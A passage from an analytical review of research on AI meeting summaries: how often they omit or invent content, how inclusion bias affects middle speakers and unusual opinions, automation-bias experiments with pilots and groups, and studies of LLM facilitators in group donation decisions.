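*Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something* repeats the 97% figure, with sensible warnings about its age and sample size, but argues that the pattern matters more than the number because summaries mostly fail by leaving things out. The 2024 results fit this pattern, with 166 of 175 summaries missing information and only 43 containing inventions. But the pattern depends on how researchers define and sample errors. The later collection of 200 summaries drew on the same set of meetings and four of the same five models, but the team had revised its definitions and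 chosen a different sample. In that collection, 143 summaries contained hallucinations, nearly as many as the 161 with total omissions. Omissions were probably more common than inventions in these older models, but the ratio is very uncertain.

Automatic scores don't reliably detect these errors. Kirstein and colleagues compared their annotators' judgments of LED's summaries with common automatic measures of summary quality. In about a third of the pairings of a measure with an error type, the score either didn't reflect the error or tended to rise with it. For instance, summaries with more serious inventions tended to score higher on BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences.

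Newer models write better summaries, but neither of two recent studies can update the 97% figure, because neither counts summaries that leave out something important. Porada and colleagues had an AI judge score meeting summaries by a system that used GPT-5.5. It gave them 4.60 for coherence and 3.10 for faithfulness to the meeting, apparently out of 5. Adding the organisation's other material raised the scores to 4.91 and 3.40. The summaries were more coherent than faithful, which can make it hard for a reader to judge whether to check the transcript. Outside meetings, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) tested five recent models by having them write an abstract for the paper itself, and found factual errors when each claim was checked against the text.

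### Who gets into the summary of a parliamentary debate

Omissions from a summary are more worrying when they affect some speakers more than others. *Inclusion bias* is a systematic difference in how often the contributions of different speakers or groups appear in a summary. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) looked for it in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates (1,242 speeches) from 2005 and 2006.

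The researchers needed a measure that would detect when a summary left out a speaker. Standard scores compare a whole summary with a whole debate, and they showed why this fails with a small invented example. John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would be a waste, and Ringo wants pastries. A faithful summary scored 0.79, and one that left Ringo out still scored 0.71.

The researchers therefore scored each speaker separately. A language model read only the summary and reconstructed what each person had said. The researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. BERTScore's *recall* measures how much of the speech made it into the summary, so a gap in recall between groups indicates inclusion bias. Its *precision* measures how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker is supported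 by the speech, so a gap in precision indicates that the summary misrepresents some groups more than others. Three people checked reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

With this method, the doughnut summary that left out Ringo scored 0.51 and the faithful one scored 0.77, but a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.56. A low score can therefore mean that the summary dropped a speaker or that it reworded the speaker's point. This matters little when comparing early and late speakers, because there is little reason to expect a model to paraphrase one group more than the other. It matters more when comparing languages or parties, because their speeches may differ in style.

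Speaking order had the largest effect. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts a speaker's score from their place in the debate, with x running from 0 for the start to 1 for the end:

logit(score) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

The logit transformation keeps predicted scores between 0 and 1. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients were −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311, which give predicted scores of 0.46 at the start, 0.17 in the middle and 0.22 at the end. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5 had an order bias, but its coefficients imply a mild decline from 0.50 to 0.40. Summaries by two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the last speakers and often left out people who spoke in the middle.

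The team tried to correct this in three ways. The first was to tell the models to give all speakers equal attention. The second was to have them summarise each speech separately, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, and then combine the results. The third was a longer version of the second, in which the model merged all the positions, all the arguments and so on before writing the final summary. The predicted scores below are calculated from the published coefficients.

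| Model and method | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole debate at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, longer version | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, whole debate at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, told to attend equally | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, longer version | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Asking for equal attention did not reduce the bias in any model, and with GPT-5 it coincided with lower scores for everyone. The longer version evened out the scores by raising those of middle speakers, though early speakers' scores fell somewhat. The shorter version was risky with the small models. With Phi-4, it raised the predicted score at the end of a debate from 0.19 to 0.55 but left the middle at 0.08. Splitting the work into steps can therefore help, but a company should test the exact procedure it plans to use.

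Speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles also got lower scores. The team used the number of articles as a rough guide to how much training data the models had seen. Scores were lower even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so the summarising model may not be the only cause. The translators often went through an intermediate language, which can lose meaning, and the scoring software is weaker in less common languages. Summarising in steps helped little here.

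Left-of-centre parties fared better in the summaries by both Claude models, and in Phi-4's summaries once the stepwise methods had reduced the order effect. The difference was mainly in recall: more of what these parties said got into the summaries. The published formula for this comparison adjusts for speaking order but not for language or speech length. If right-of-centre groups had more speakers from countries whose languages fared badly, some of the apparent political bias would be a language effect. The party result is therefore weaker evidence than the result on speaking order, which has fewer rival explanations.

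### How well unusual opinions survive

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined summaries of written public comments. The researchers asked 300 Americans for their opinions on each of ten questions, on topics such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance, and had 18 models summarise the answers. They then collected 4,500 judgments in which people wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. They trained a separate model on 3,600 of these judgments and tested it on the other 900. This model scores how well a summary represents each opinion, from 0 to 1.

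In the main comparison, "minority" opinions are those with rare reasons or experiences, and the people who hold them may agree with the majority on the question. Software converted each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, grouped the opinions by stance or topic, and marked roughly the most isolated tenth of each group. For example, one person argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and another, asked how AI had changed their life, described using it to ferment kombucha.

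Across all models and topics, these opinions scored 0.0364 lower than the rest. When the researchers selected the same number of opinions at random, the difference was 0.0011. This comparison shows that the first gap is very unlikely to be an accident of how many opinions fell into each group. The paper emphasises that the first gap is 34 times the second, but this ratio is a poor guide to the gap's size because random groups should differ by almost nothing, and dividing by such a small number makes any real gap look enormous.

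The judge's scale from 0 to 1 covers eight points of the original scale, so 0.0364 is about 0.29 of a step on the 1 to 5 ratings people gave. It is also about half the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models (0.622 and 0.550). That would be hard to notice for most individual opinions.

The same average gap can result from very different losses. A gap of 0.29 would arise if 29% of the unusual opinions each dropped by one step, say from "good" to "slightly good", or if about 7% fell from the top rating to the bottom and the rest lost nothing. Slightly blurring many opinions probably matters little to a decision, but losing 7% of them completely could matter a lot. The judge is also too imprecise to identify which opinions a summary dropped, since its representativeness scores correlated at only about 0.5 with people's own ratings.

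In a larger survey, the researchers put two of the questions to 1,000 people each and asked whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. Those who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs, or about 0.6 of a step, and about 0.02 lower on how AI had changed their lives. The software had not marked most of these people, and many of them wrote hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". A tentative objection in a meeting could be affected in the same way, particularly if the assistant removes hesitations before it summarises.

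Unlike the Parliament study, this one found no meaningful effect of order. It tested order on only two models, one of them GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5 had only a mild order effect in the parliamentary debates. The tasks also differed, because a summary of anonymous comments doesn't have to track who made each point.

### From speeches and comments to meetings

A debate in the Parliament study had about 25 speeches, most of them prepared remarks on a single subject. In QMSum's product-design meetings, four people took an average of 536 turns per meeting. None of the four would speak only in the middle, so a bias against the middle would mostly affect which topics the summary covers, rather than which speakers. It could still leave out someone who joins for one item, such as an engineer who comes in halfway through to explain that a safety certificate is about to expire.

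Important remarks might be easier to keep when summarizing a conversation, because people react to them. If Tom says "wait, that rules out the cheaper one", the model has a strong clue that the engineer's remark matters, but it gets no such clue if everyone moves on. A recap of a five-person meeting could also give each person several lines, whereas a short summary of 300 comments has to merge or drop most individual opinions. The gap found for unusual opinions may therefore be smaller in meetings, although spoken objections are often less complete than written comments.

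Summaries are also meant to leave things out. The AI summaries in the collection of 200 averaged 117 words for meetings of about 9,070 words, or one word for every 78. A fair comparison would be with human-written summaries of the same length. Kirstein and colleagues used human-written summaries of about 109 words as error-free references, which suggests that brevity alone doesn't make a summary bad. But neither the Parliament study nor the opinion study scored human-written summaries, so they can't show whether a person would have treated middle speakers or unusual opinions any better.

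Even a biased recap may support the right choice. Suppose the supplier team has mentioned all five advantages, with everyone repeating A's two and only one person stating each of B's three. If the recap keeps each repeated point with probability r and each single mention with probability s, it will contain on average 2r of A's advantages and 3s of B's, so B stays ahead as long as s is more than two-thirds of r. An assistant that keeps 90% of repeated points and 70% of single mentions is clearly biased, but its recap still includes more of B's advantages on average, 2.1 to A's 1.8. If it keeps only 50% of single mentions, A leads by 1.8 to 1.5.

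None of these audits measured r and s. Researchers could do so with recordings of groups working on hidden profiles, where they already know which facts identify the best option and how often each came up. They would run the recordings through several assistants and count how many of those facts survive. This count would include the loss of a fact such as a supplier's safety certificate but ignore the loss of small talk. Researchers could also have actors re-record the same lines in different accents, or move a remark to another part of the meeting. For comparison, they could give the same recordings to human minute-takers with the same word limit.

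## Laboratory studies of automation bias in crews and groups

Most meeting recaps have several readers, so if one overlooks an error, another might catch it. In the 1990s, psychologists tested a version of this idea on people flying simulated aircraft with an automated aid and found no sign that a second person helped. Newer experiments with AI advice have had mixed results, with groups following wrong advice more often than individuals in one experiment and less often in another. None of these experiments used meeting notes, so how well their findings apply to recaps depends largely on how closely a recap resembles a cockpit display or a computer's prediction.

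### An aid can help overall and hurt when it is wrong

In *Automation*, Skitka described five NASA-funded experiments that Skitka's team ran in close collaboration with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. In the first, 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights alone. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Some also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond.

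Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right, so the students could avoid every error by looking at another part of the screen.

The aid raised accuracy across all events from 83.68% to 88.67%. But on the six events it failed to announce, Skitka reports accuracy of 65% with the aid and 97% without it. The true gap was probably wider, because students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which is 59% accuracy. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six.

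The averages show where the aid helped and where it hurt. The "about 6" figure is the total minus the other two rows.

| Events | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

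Each event that the aid got right added about 0.13 correct responses, and each one it got wrong subtracted about 0.52. At those rates, the aid would reduce the total number of correct responses if it were wrong about more than a fifth of events. In the experiment, it was wrong about 12%. People would probably rely less on an aid that was wrong more often, so the real threshold could be higher.

A recap could have the same mixed effect. A team that reads one may remember most of the meeting better than it would without it, but be more likely to forget a safety certificate that the recap leaves out.

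The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors, but knowing in general that the aid could fail wasn't enough to make most students check it.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the display made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). These figures are rough because there were only 39 students, and some may have reported this feeling because they knew they had relied on the aid.

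### Adding a second crew member

The second experiment tested whether a partner would help. Skitka's team recruited 144 students; 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Each crew completed four flights, during which the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In the pairs, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the display. Co-pilots also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

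The researchers also varied the training. They told some crews they could check the aid's instructions against the map and gauges, and told others they had to. They taught a third set of crews about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, and also told them to check every instruction. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions.

On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six possible errors of each kind. Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference to either number. Training affected only commission errors.

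| Training | Average commission errors (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| Crews could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Crews must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Crews learned about the bias and must check the aid | 2.59 |

Crews that learned about the bias made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other sets of crews, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Only telling crews to check did not produce a significant improvement.

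*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) found no significant difference between two-person crews and individuals. A rough calculation shows how large a benefit the experiment could have missed. Crews missed 31% of the unannounced events, an average of 1.85 omission errors. If two people each missed 31% and noticed events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and pairs would average about 0.6 omission errors. With 48 crews of each kind, the researchers would almost certainly have detected a drop that large. But crews varied a lot, and a drop of less than about 0.7 would not have reached significance. The second person clearly didn't provide the full benefit of an independent observer, but could have prevented a quarter of the omissions without the experiment detecting it.

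The arithmetic probably reduced what co-pilots could contribute. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Co-pilots with nothing else to do might have caught more errors. They were more like people in a live meeting, who are too busy talking and listening to watch the notes closely, than like a colleague who reads the recap the next morning.

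NASA researchers ran a parallel study with pilots in two-person crews and found automation bias there too, so cockpit experience evidently doesn't remove it. Because all of these pilots flew in pairs, the results can't show whether they would have made more errors alone.

Learning about the bias reduced the errors crews made by following wrong instructions, but not the errors they made when the aid missed an event. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives a wary person something to check. When the aid misses an event, the crew has no cue to look and must keep scanning the gauges throughout the flight. The "Verify" prompt may have failed for a related reason. It appeared beside every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't help crews decide which ones to check. A notice at the foot of every recap warning that AI can make mistakes would have the same weakness.

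If this explanation is right, training would help a team catch wrong entries in a recap more than missing ones. Tom might double-check a line that assigns him the slides, but he would be less likely to notice that the recap doesn't mention the safety certificate.

### Why three reviewers may catch no more than one

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, a tendency psychologists call *social loafing*. In an experiment that Skitka cites, Harkins and Szymanski (1989) found that people in groups of three came up with only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when they watched a screen for brief flashes, a task similar to watching gauges.

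The presence of other people can also improve performance. Skitka describes a 1920 study in which 93% of people thought of more word associations with others present than alone. A second reader could therefore make the first more or less careful.

Suppose a recap wrongly assigns Serena's slides to Tom, and a careful reviewer has a 30% chance of catching the error. Three equally careful reviewers working independently would all miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so they would catch it 66% of the time. If each of them relaxes because two other people are also checking, and each person's chance of catching the error falls to 12%, all three would miss it with probability 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or 68%, and the team would catch it 32% of the time. That is about as good as one careful reviewer, but the team may trust the recap more because three people have read it.

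Loafing has to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of having three reviewers. If each reviewer became a quarter less likely to catch the error, the same drop as in the object-uses task, at least one of the three would still catch it 53% of the time.

Reviewers can also fall short of 66% without loafing, because they tend to notice the same things. Suppose half the errors in a recap are conspicuous and half are subtle, and each reviewer catches a conspicuous error 55% of the time and a subtle one 5% of the time. The average is still 30%, but three reviewers would catch 91% of the conspicuous errors and 14% of the subtle ones, or 53% overall.

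| How the reviewers behave | Each reviewer catches | Three reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and independent | 30% | 66% |
| A quarter less likely to catch it | 22.5% | 53% |
| Much more relaxed | 12% | 32% |
| Careful, but half the errors are subtle | 30% on average | 53% |

To correct an error, someone has to notice it and then act on it. In the crew experiment, a co-pilot who saw a gauge turn red had to tell the pilot, who pressed the button. If each of three careful reviewers spoke up about only half the errors they noticed, the team would correct 39% of them.

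A stronger sense of responsibility might counteract loafing, but it seems hard to impose. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it may only show that careful people also tend to feel accountable.

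Responsibility for checking a line in a meeting recap often depends on what the line says. People have good reason to check a line that assigns them work. If the recap omits a task, no one is named as responsible for it, and each reader can assume that someone else would have noticed the omission.

### Groups followed AI predictions more than individuals did

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, a task that requires much more judgment than reading a gauge. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 326 people online, of whom 93 worked alone and the rest worked in 92 groups of two or three. Everyone saw each defendant's profile and a prediction by COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used. Groups discussed the case in a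 text chat and had to reach a consensus. Participants practised with feedback, so they could see how often the program was wrong, and then judged six defendants for a bonus of 40 cents per correct answer.

Groups agreed with the program in 73% of cases and individuals in 60%. When the program was wrong, groups agreed with it 68% of the time and individuals 53%. When it was right, groups rejected its prediction 24% of the time and individuals 37%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups (57.8%) and individuals (55.3%).

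The extra agreement made little difference to accuracy because the program was correct for only 57% of the defendants in the pool. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed with it at the same rates, groups would have scored about 72% and individuals about 61%. Agreeing with an AI more often therefore helps when the AI is usually right, as a recap may be for routine items, but it also makes people more likely to accept the AI's remaining errors.

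The chat logs suggest one reason groups agreed with the program more. Each chat opened with the program's prediction, and some groups began by discussing whether they agreed with it. Others used it to settle disputes. A member of one deadlocked group wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

A simple model shows how much this habit could matter. Suppose each person in a group is as likely to agree with the program as someone working alone, groups of three go with the majority, and pairs who disagree go with the program. Applied to the 92 groups, of which 49 had three members and 43 had two, the model gives the following predictions.

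| | Individuals who agreed with the program | Groups, predicted | Groups, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program was wrong | 53% | 65% | 68% |
| Program was right | 63% | 77% | 76% |

The match is closer than one would expect from such a crude model, which ignores differences in case difficulty and group members' influence on each other. The chat logs also provide examples of tiebreaks without showing how common they were. Still, the model shows that groups could follow an AI more than individuals do, even if no member trusted it more, because they could use it to settle disagreements. Two colleagues who remember a meeting differently could use the recap in much the same way.

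Chiang and colleagues measured how much each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. Groups whose members differed more on this measure agreed with the program less, but they weren't more accurate.

### Teams resisted wrong answers to logic puzzles

A smaller experiment found the opposite pattern. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (2026), Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students. Twenty-two students used a simulated AI chatbot alone, and the rest used it in teams of four. The chatbot gave right answers to 13 puzzles and wrong answers to six. The researchers put nine of the right answers first so that participants would come to trust it.

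Everyone first answered each puzzle alone. The researchers then counted how often people or teams started with a right answer, saw wrong advice and switched to a wrong answer. Teams did this less often than individuals. Teams also solved more puzzles, finishing with scores of 75% to 79%, compared with 69% for individuals and 68% for the chatbot by itself.

This evidence is weak. The paper reports six teams, although its test statistics imply seven, and with so few, one or two unusually good teams could have produced much of the difference.

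The two experiments differ in many ways, but the type of task may explain much of the difference in their results. Someone who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, so one person who spots the chatbot's mistake can convince the whole team, whereas nobody can prove in a chat that a defendant will reoffend. This explanation would fit Meub and Proeger's finding that groups reduced anchoring on factual questions but not when they estimated probabilities.

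Some recap errors are like the puzzles in that one person can prove the right answer. If the notes give a deadline of 15 May and a team member finds "the fifth of May" in the transcript, that settles the question. It is harder to prove whether the team agreed on supplier B or merely stopped objecting, and the team could easily use a label such as "Aligned" as the tiebreaker.

The students also had to commit to an answer before they saw the chatbot's, whereas Chiang's participants saw the program's prediction from the start. Live notes are closer to Chiang's setup, since people can read them before making up their minds.

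In *When in Doubt!*, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) had 256 people work in pairs to choose the best of ten travel routes with help from an imperfect AI. Pairs had to consider either four or eight constraints, such as travel time and fares. Some received exact figures, while others received ranges or probabilities. Pairs with more complex or uncertain tasks were less accurate and disagreed with the AI more. Their choices still improved after they saw its advice, particularly on complex tasks, apparently because they combined it with their own judgment. Everyone worked in pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have done alone.

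### Making corrections harder changes which errors people make

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people, each working alone, to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that an AI had produced the figures, but had prepared them by hand to control the errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had the extra work of typing the right one. Everyone checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four came with wrong figures and three with right ones.

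The extra work of typing a correction led people to leave more of the AI's figures unchanged, whether right or wrong. The abstract emphasises that these people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but accuracy did not differ once the researchers adjusted for people's characteristics and the time they took.

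Correcting a shared recap can take more work than typing a number. Someone who finds an error in a Zoom meeting summary, for example, may have to write to the host, explain the problem and perhaps argue about it. Some people will decide that fixing a slightly wrong sentence isn't worth the trouble.

The type of error mattered much more than the extra typing. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. A recap that gives "15%" when the slide shows "50%" is like the first kind of error. One that reports a tentative suggestion as a decision is more like the last, since a reader has to know how the team normally makes decisions to notice the error.

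A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. If that holds for recaps, a team that gets a few bad ones at the start won't necessarily learn to check the rest.

People's attitudes mattered more. Those who had expressed scepticism about AI and automation a week before the task caught more errors and were more accurate overall. However, only 1,230 of the participants had answered the attitude questions, and scepticism can't be randomly assigned, so something else about these people might explain the result. It still suggests that who checks the recap matters, as well as how many people do.

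### People also reject AI output that is right

Sceptics in the emissions study caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. One table, from BlackBerry, came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

Discussion can make this problem worse. In the puzzle experiment, some teams talked before they saw the chatbot's answer and others saw it first. Natali and colleagues found that the teams that talked first were less likely to be misled by wrong advice but more likely to stick with a wrong answer after seeing the right one. The researchers suspect that talking first entrenched the teams' views. The shorter time these teams had to consider the advice, one minute instead of two, may also matter.

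Those teams would have made many more errors if they had ignored the chatbot. Combining their members' first answers, weighted by confidence, would have produced 38 errors. The teams made 32 after discussion, and 19 after seeing the chatbot's advice and talking for another minute. The paper's abstract describes deliberation with peers as the most powerful booster of performance, but these teams improved more after the AI's advice.

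In meetings, people may have more chances to change a correct line than to accept a false one. Suppose 18 lines of a 20-line recap are right and two are wrong. A suspicious reviewer who corrects half of the wrong lines and changes a tenth of the right ones will fix one error and introduce 1.8 new ones on average. To improve the record, this reviewer would have to change fewer than one of the 18 correct lines on average.

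Such mistakes are plausible because people misremember what they said. Serena may sincerely remember offering to draft the slides by Friday, when she promised to finish them. If the recap records her promise correctly but Tom and Priya defer to her memory, the team will introduce an error into the recap. Checking the transcript before changing anything would usually prevent this, if the team kept one.

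### How far the findings apply to recaps

Students in the flight simulator had an unusually good way to check the aid, because the gauges were always accurate, worked independently of it, and could be read at a glance. A transcript is a poorer check on a meeting summary because the summary is usually based on it, so both can contain the same misheard word. Only a recording or someone's memory can then expose the error.

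Checking a recap against the meeting transcript also takes much longer than checking a gauge. Most people need more than half an hour to read a 9,000-word transcript. If people won't look at a gauge, they seem unlikely to read a transcript for every meeting. They can search for a particular name or number much faster, but that helps only if they already suspect a mistake.

Readers of a recap, however, have more time to notice a problem. In the simulator, people had only ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal. A wrong action item can stay in Tom's task list for a week, and he may discover the error when he starts the work or when Serena asks why he is making her slides. The extra time helps more with tasks than with live notes, where the group may have voted by the time anyone objects.

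People who attended the meeting can also easily check the summary against their own memory. Someone who made a promise or raised an objection is likely to remember it, so even a quick reading may reveal an error that a stranger could find only in the transcript. But memory is a less independent check than a gauge. Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they often remembered seeing cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. A participant who reads that the team approved the budget could similarly come to remember an approval, especially if everyone expected one.

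Also sending the recap to people who missed the meeting does little to raise the chance that someone will catch an error about what was said. If one participant has a 30% chance of noticing that the recap names the wrong owner, sending it to two absent managers as well leaves the chance that anyone notices close to 30%. The managers might still use their own knowledge to catch a different kind of error. For example, one who handles contracts could know that supplier B's safety certificate expires in March and ask why the recap doesn't mention it.

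## Experiments in which AI summarises or facilitates a live group discussion

The automation-bias experiments tested the effect of wrong advice, but even an accurate AI summary might influence a group's decision. To study effects on live decisions, researchers have added an AI facilitator, a language model that posts messages to a group during its discussion. Participants often liked the facilitator, and in one large experiment it led them to share more facts. But there is little sign that it improved their decisions, and some evidence that it changed how they divided money.

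### What studies of individual readers can tell us about groups

In a test by researchers at the University of California San Diego, 84% of people said they would buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review, compared with 52% after reading the original. If three people read the summary and voted without discussing it, each with an 84% chance of voting to buy, a majority would vote to buy 93% of the time. With the original review, a majority would do so 53% of the time. The vote would therefore widen the gap from 32 percentage points to 40.

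A gap this large is probably not typical. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the San Diego team of Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues also had language models summarise 1,000 electronics reviews and checked whether the sentiment changed. With GPT-3.5 it changed in 16% of cases, becoming more negative (8.1%) about as often as more positive (7.9%). Even if every reader of a more positive summary went from refusing to buying, purchases would rise by only about eight percentage points. The rest of the gap would have to come from the choice of reviews, or from changes too subtle for labels like "positive" and "neutral" to capture, such as dropping one complaint from a review that stays positive overall.

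News interviews are closer to meetings because people take turns speaking. GPT-3.5's summaries changed the sentiment of 25% of them, most often from negative to neutral. A similar change in a meeting recap could make an argument look like a calm exchange. Another AI model assigned the sentiment labels, so some of these changes may be labelling errors. Newer models may also change the sentiment less often.

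People who attend a meeting hear the discussion before they read the recap. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether this order matters. They had 278 people rate four products from their descriptions, rate them again after reading either an AI summary or customer reviews, and rate them a third time after reading the other source. Whichever source people read first anchored their judgment. Reviews could still change the ratings of people who had started with the summary, but the summary could not displace an impression formed from the reviews. When the two sources conflicted, people sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

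If this holds for meetings, a recap will influence absent managers and latecomers more than people who heard the whole discussion. Asking readers whether a recap influenced them would be a poor test, because participants in the experiment said the reviews were more helpful than the summary, even though the summary sometimes affected their ratings more.

Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries made polarised online discussions seem balanced. Showing readers what percentage of commenters agreed made them conform more to the majority. A label such as "Aligned" in meeting notes might also increase conformity, but the people in these studies read alone and could not discuss what they read with anyone.

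### Dividing real donations with an AI facilitator

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of steering in live groups. The Google DeepMind researchers asked groups of three to divide a budget among three charities. Each person privately chose a split, the group discussed the choice by text for five minutes, and each person then privately chose a final split. The group's decision was the average of the three final splits.

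Every group did this three times, with three new charities each time, so it discussed each of the experiment's nine charities once. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the results and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed more. This gave participants a reason to take the task seriously, but also to compromise.

The first study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. Each of its 68 groups used a different model in each round. Each model received only a short instruction to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split.

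The second study had 225 groups, used only Gemini, and consisted of three rounds in random order. One round had no facilitator. In another, Gemini acted as a summariser, with instructions to restate people's views and point out agreements and tensions. In the remaining round, it acted as what the researchers call a principles-based facilitator. It followed a list of six common problems in discussions, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and stepped in when it detected one, mostly by asking questions.

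The two studies had 879 participants in total, but only 846 different people, because some took part twice. The researchers kept the repeat participants because they had joined a different group each time.

| Average per round, second study | No facilitator | Summariser | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0–100) | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement after discussion (0–100) | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
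| Messages written by participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words written by participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Variance in messages per person | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The agreement score is a rescaled version of Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 means all three people chose the same split. Agreement rose by 31.8 points with the summariser, 26.4 with the principles-based facilitator and 28.9 with neither. The differences were not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests the summariser's true effect could be anywhere from −3 to +9 points.

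The summariser had little room to increase agreement, because at least half of the unfacilitated rounds ended in complete agreement. Parisi and colleagues attribute this partly to groups starting out with similar views, but the median score before discussion was only about 51, so people mostly reached agreement through discussion. A facilitator might help more when a group is still divided after five minutes, or when members have conflicting interests.

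Agreement barely changed, but groups divided the budget differently. Groups with the summariser gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less of the budget than groups without a facilitator, and groups with the principles-based facilitator gave it 5.5 points less. As in the budget example, measuring agreement can't reveal this shift.

### How strong the evidence of steering is

Parisi and colleagues planned their analysis of agreement in advance but describe their search for steering as exploratory. They chose the number of groups to detect changes in agreement, not in each charity's share. With nine charities and two facilitators, the second study allowed 18 comparisons. If the facilitators had no effect, about one of the 18 would be expected to reach the 5% significance threshold by chance.

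The researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons when they planned the agreement analysis, but report no such adjustment for the charities. A simple correction would divide the 0.05 threshold by 18, lowering it to about 0.003. The reported p-values for the Global Fund for Women are below 0.001, so they would remain significant. The number of charities alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

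A more serious concern is that the paper doesn't specify whether its test counted people or groups. Welch's t-test, which it used, assumes independent observations, but three people who have just agreed on a split are not independent. Each group discussed the Global Fund for Women in only one round, so about 75 groups, or 225 people, discussed it under each condition. If the test counted people, and the members of each group agreed completely, it would have understated the standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. A reported p-value of 0.001 would then correspond to a true p-value of about 0.06. This could decide whether the 3.8-point shift is convincing, though the 5.5-point shift is less likely to depend on it.

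The two shifts also share a baseline, the 75 or so groups that discussed this charity without a facilitator. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to it, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. Everyone chose a split before the discussion, so the researchers could check this by comparing the changes in people's splits, not only their final splits. This would remove much of the chance difference between groups.

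The paper also reports that in the first study, Gemini raised the share for the International Fund for Animal Welfare compared with groups that had no facilitator. But every group in the first study had a facilitator, so the baseline presumably came from the second study. This comparison is weaker because the two studies recruited their participants separately.

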